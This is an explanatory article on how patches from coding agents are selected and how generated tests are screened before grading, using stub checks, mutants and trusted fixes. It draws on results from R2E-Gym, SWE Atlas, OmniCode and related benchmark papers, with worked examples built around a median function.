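In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) chose from 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. They kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then picked the one that passed the most tests written by a second model. They also trained a verifier, a model that reads the patch and the record of the agent's work and estimates whether the patch is correct without running the patch.

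| How they chose the patch | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| No choice, one patch per task | 34.4% |
| Trained verifier | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Trained verifier and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Trained verifier, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Adding the generated tests to the verifier and the existing tests improved the result by 3.6 points. Even the best method scored 13.4 points below a perfect choice.

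Most of the generated tests gave the same result for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so they couldn't help choose between them. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the two. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that counting passes can't rank patches that pass the same number of tests, whereas a trained verifier gives each patch its own score.

Some generated tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. They were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some tasks, which can be enough to change which patch is chosen. If eight of ten tests give two patches the same result, one toxic test can cancel the one test that favours the correct patch, leaving the patches tied. Jain and colleagues reduced this effect by running tests only on the patches that the verifier had scored highest, which raised the result from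 49.8% to 51.0%.

Additional tests sometimes helped more than additional patches. With 16 patches per task, the score was 47.6%. Adding five more patches raised it to 48.4%, while adding five more runs of the test-writing model instead raised it to 49.3%. All these results come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Current agents resolve far more tasks on the first attempt, so the gains may differ now.

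*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) recommends using several tests that reproduce the bug, so that one wrong test has less influence. It also found that existing tests can make up for a poor choice. In one task, an earlier selection method chose a wrong patch that failed five existing tests the method hadn't run.

A method for selecting among patches can also favour those without tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a method that grouped identical patches, chose from the largest group and broke ties in favour of shorter code. Patches with the same fix but different tests went into separate groups, so patches without tests tended to be chosen. A revised version groups patches by the fix alone, then prefers those that include a test.

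### Screening tests before relying on them

Anyone who has a trusted fix can check a generated test before using it to grade patches. The test should fail on the original code, pass on the trusted fix, fail on deliberately broken versions and pass on correct alternatives. The table shows the results of these checks for five tests of `median([3, 1, 10, 2])`. The original code returns 3 and the trusted fix returns 2.5. One broken version is a stub that always returns `None`, and another returns 2.9. The correct alternative returns the exact fraction 5/2, which Python treats as equal to 2.5.

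| Assertion | Fails on the original | Passes on the trusted fix | Fails on the stub | Fails on 2.9 | Accepts the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `r is not None` | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `r == 2` | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| `2 < r < 3` | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `str(r) == "2.5"` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `r == 2.5` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last of the five tests passes every check. The stub eliminates none of them, because even the sanity check fails on a function that returns nothing.

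*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stub of this kind to grade tests. In 90 of the benchmark's tasks, an agent must write tests for existing code. The tests have to pass on the working code and fail when an empty stub replaces it, which is a very coarse form of mutation testing. A language model also checks that the agent has listed its tests accurately and covered the required cases. GPT-5.4 did best, passing all three checks in 44% of its attempts.

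Agents sometimes failed even the stub check. Paperless-ngx, a document manager, has a function called `handle_mail_rule` that processes incoming email, and the stub replaced its body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that had already been processed and asserted that the result was 0, that a counter stayed at 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages, all of which are also true when the function does nothing.

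Raghavendra and colleagues give this as an example of weak assertions, but all three assertions check for exact values, and the expected values are correct. The problem is the input, because the function has nothing to do when the messages are old. Their reference solution instead tests cases where the function has to act, such as deleting two of the three messages in a mailbox.

*OmniCode* (2026) applies a stricter standard by using wrong patches from agents' failed attempts. A generated test succeeds only if it passes on the reference patch and fails on all the wrong patches (up to three per task). The wrong patches are much more like what a grader will have to judge than a stub is.

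To check that tests accept correct alternatives, researchers need patches that they already believe are correct. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a project that kept a new test only if it passed with the reference patch and with every other patch that two language models hadn't marked as wrong. This method relies on the models' labels. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 patches that the models had marked as wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other agreed with 12.

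### What screening changed in one benchmark

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, combined all four checks. They built benchmark tasks from records of developers working with coding agents, and had an agent write the tests. It could revise them several times to meet these conditions:

1. The tests pass on the reference patch in three fresh runs.
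2. At least one test of the requested change fails on the original code.
3. The tests reject every mutant. Each mutant is a version of the reference patch that breaks one stated requirement.
4. The tests give the right verdict on a patch by another agent, which has seen only the original code and the task description. The test-writing agent reads this patch and decides for itself whether it meets the requirements.

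The test-writing agent never saw the mutants' code. If a mutant passed the tests, the agent learned only which requirement the mutant broke, what input triggered the fault and what should have failed. This made it harder for the agent to write a test that fitted only that mutant.

Lu and colleagues compared the first drafts of the tests with the final versions on 30 tasks where the process had changed them. GPT-6 Astra, another language model, labelled 87 patches from each of two models as correct or incorrect. The last three columns again use the formula and a starting chance of 60%.

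| Patches from | Tests | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Weight of a pass | Correct after a pass | Correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | First draft | 32.0% | 8.1% | 3.9 | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Final | 66.0% | 24.3% | 2.7 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | First draft | 19.1% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | Final | 51.1% | 30.0% | 1.7 | 72% | 51% |

The first drafts of the tests rejected most correct patches, usually because they required details of the reference patch. Loosening the tests fixed much of this problem but also let more wrong patches pass. The final tests are better overall, mainly because a failure is now stronger evidence that a patch is wrong. A pass became only slightly stronger evidence that a GPT-5.5 patch is correct, and weaker evidence that a GPT-5.6 Terra patch is.

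These percentages are based on small numbers. For GPT-5.6 Terra, three wrong patches out of 37 passed the first drafts of the tests and nine passed the final versions. The apparent drop in how strongly a pass indicates a correct patch could easily be chance.

Human-written tests don't necessarily do better. On a different set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro's official tests accepted 67.5% of the patches that the same model labeled correct and 40.0% of those it labeled wrong, so a patch labeled correct was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as one labeled wrong.

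### Screening without a trusted fix

An agent working on a new bug has no trusted fix, but it can run its test on the original code. If the test passes there, it doesn't reproduce the bug. The agent can also run the test several times to see whether the result is stable, and replace the patched function with a stub to see whether the test fails.

A failure on the original code needs checking, because a test with a typo fails on any version of the code. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes a method that ranks tests whose assertion failed above tests that failed in some other way, and puts tests that didn't run properly last. This ranking makes sense for bugs that produce wrong results, but less sense for bugs that crash the program. A good test of the `kernS` crash, for example, would fail before it reached its assertion.

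Some tests search the source files for an expected piece of text instead of running the code. A patch can contain that text and still be wrong. *SWE-Universe* (2026) rejects such tests, and a grader can do the same without a reference fix.

Candidate patches can stand in for the trusted fix. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes a method that generates three patches and several tests, then keeps the tests that fail on the original code and pass on at least one patch. The method ranks the remaining tests by how many patches they pass on, and breaks ties by how much code they run.

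Agreement between tests and patches is useful evidence if their mistakes are independent. But suppose all three candidate patches for `median` return the lower middle value. The wrong test, `r == 2`, fails on the original code and passes on every patch, so it gets the top rank. The correct test, `r == 2.5`, fails on all three patches, so the method discards it. To catch this mistake, someone has to work out from the issue what the median of those four numbers should be.
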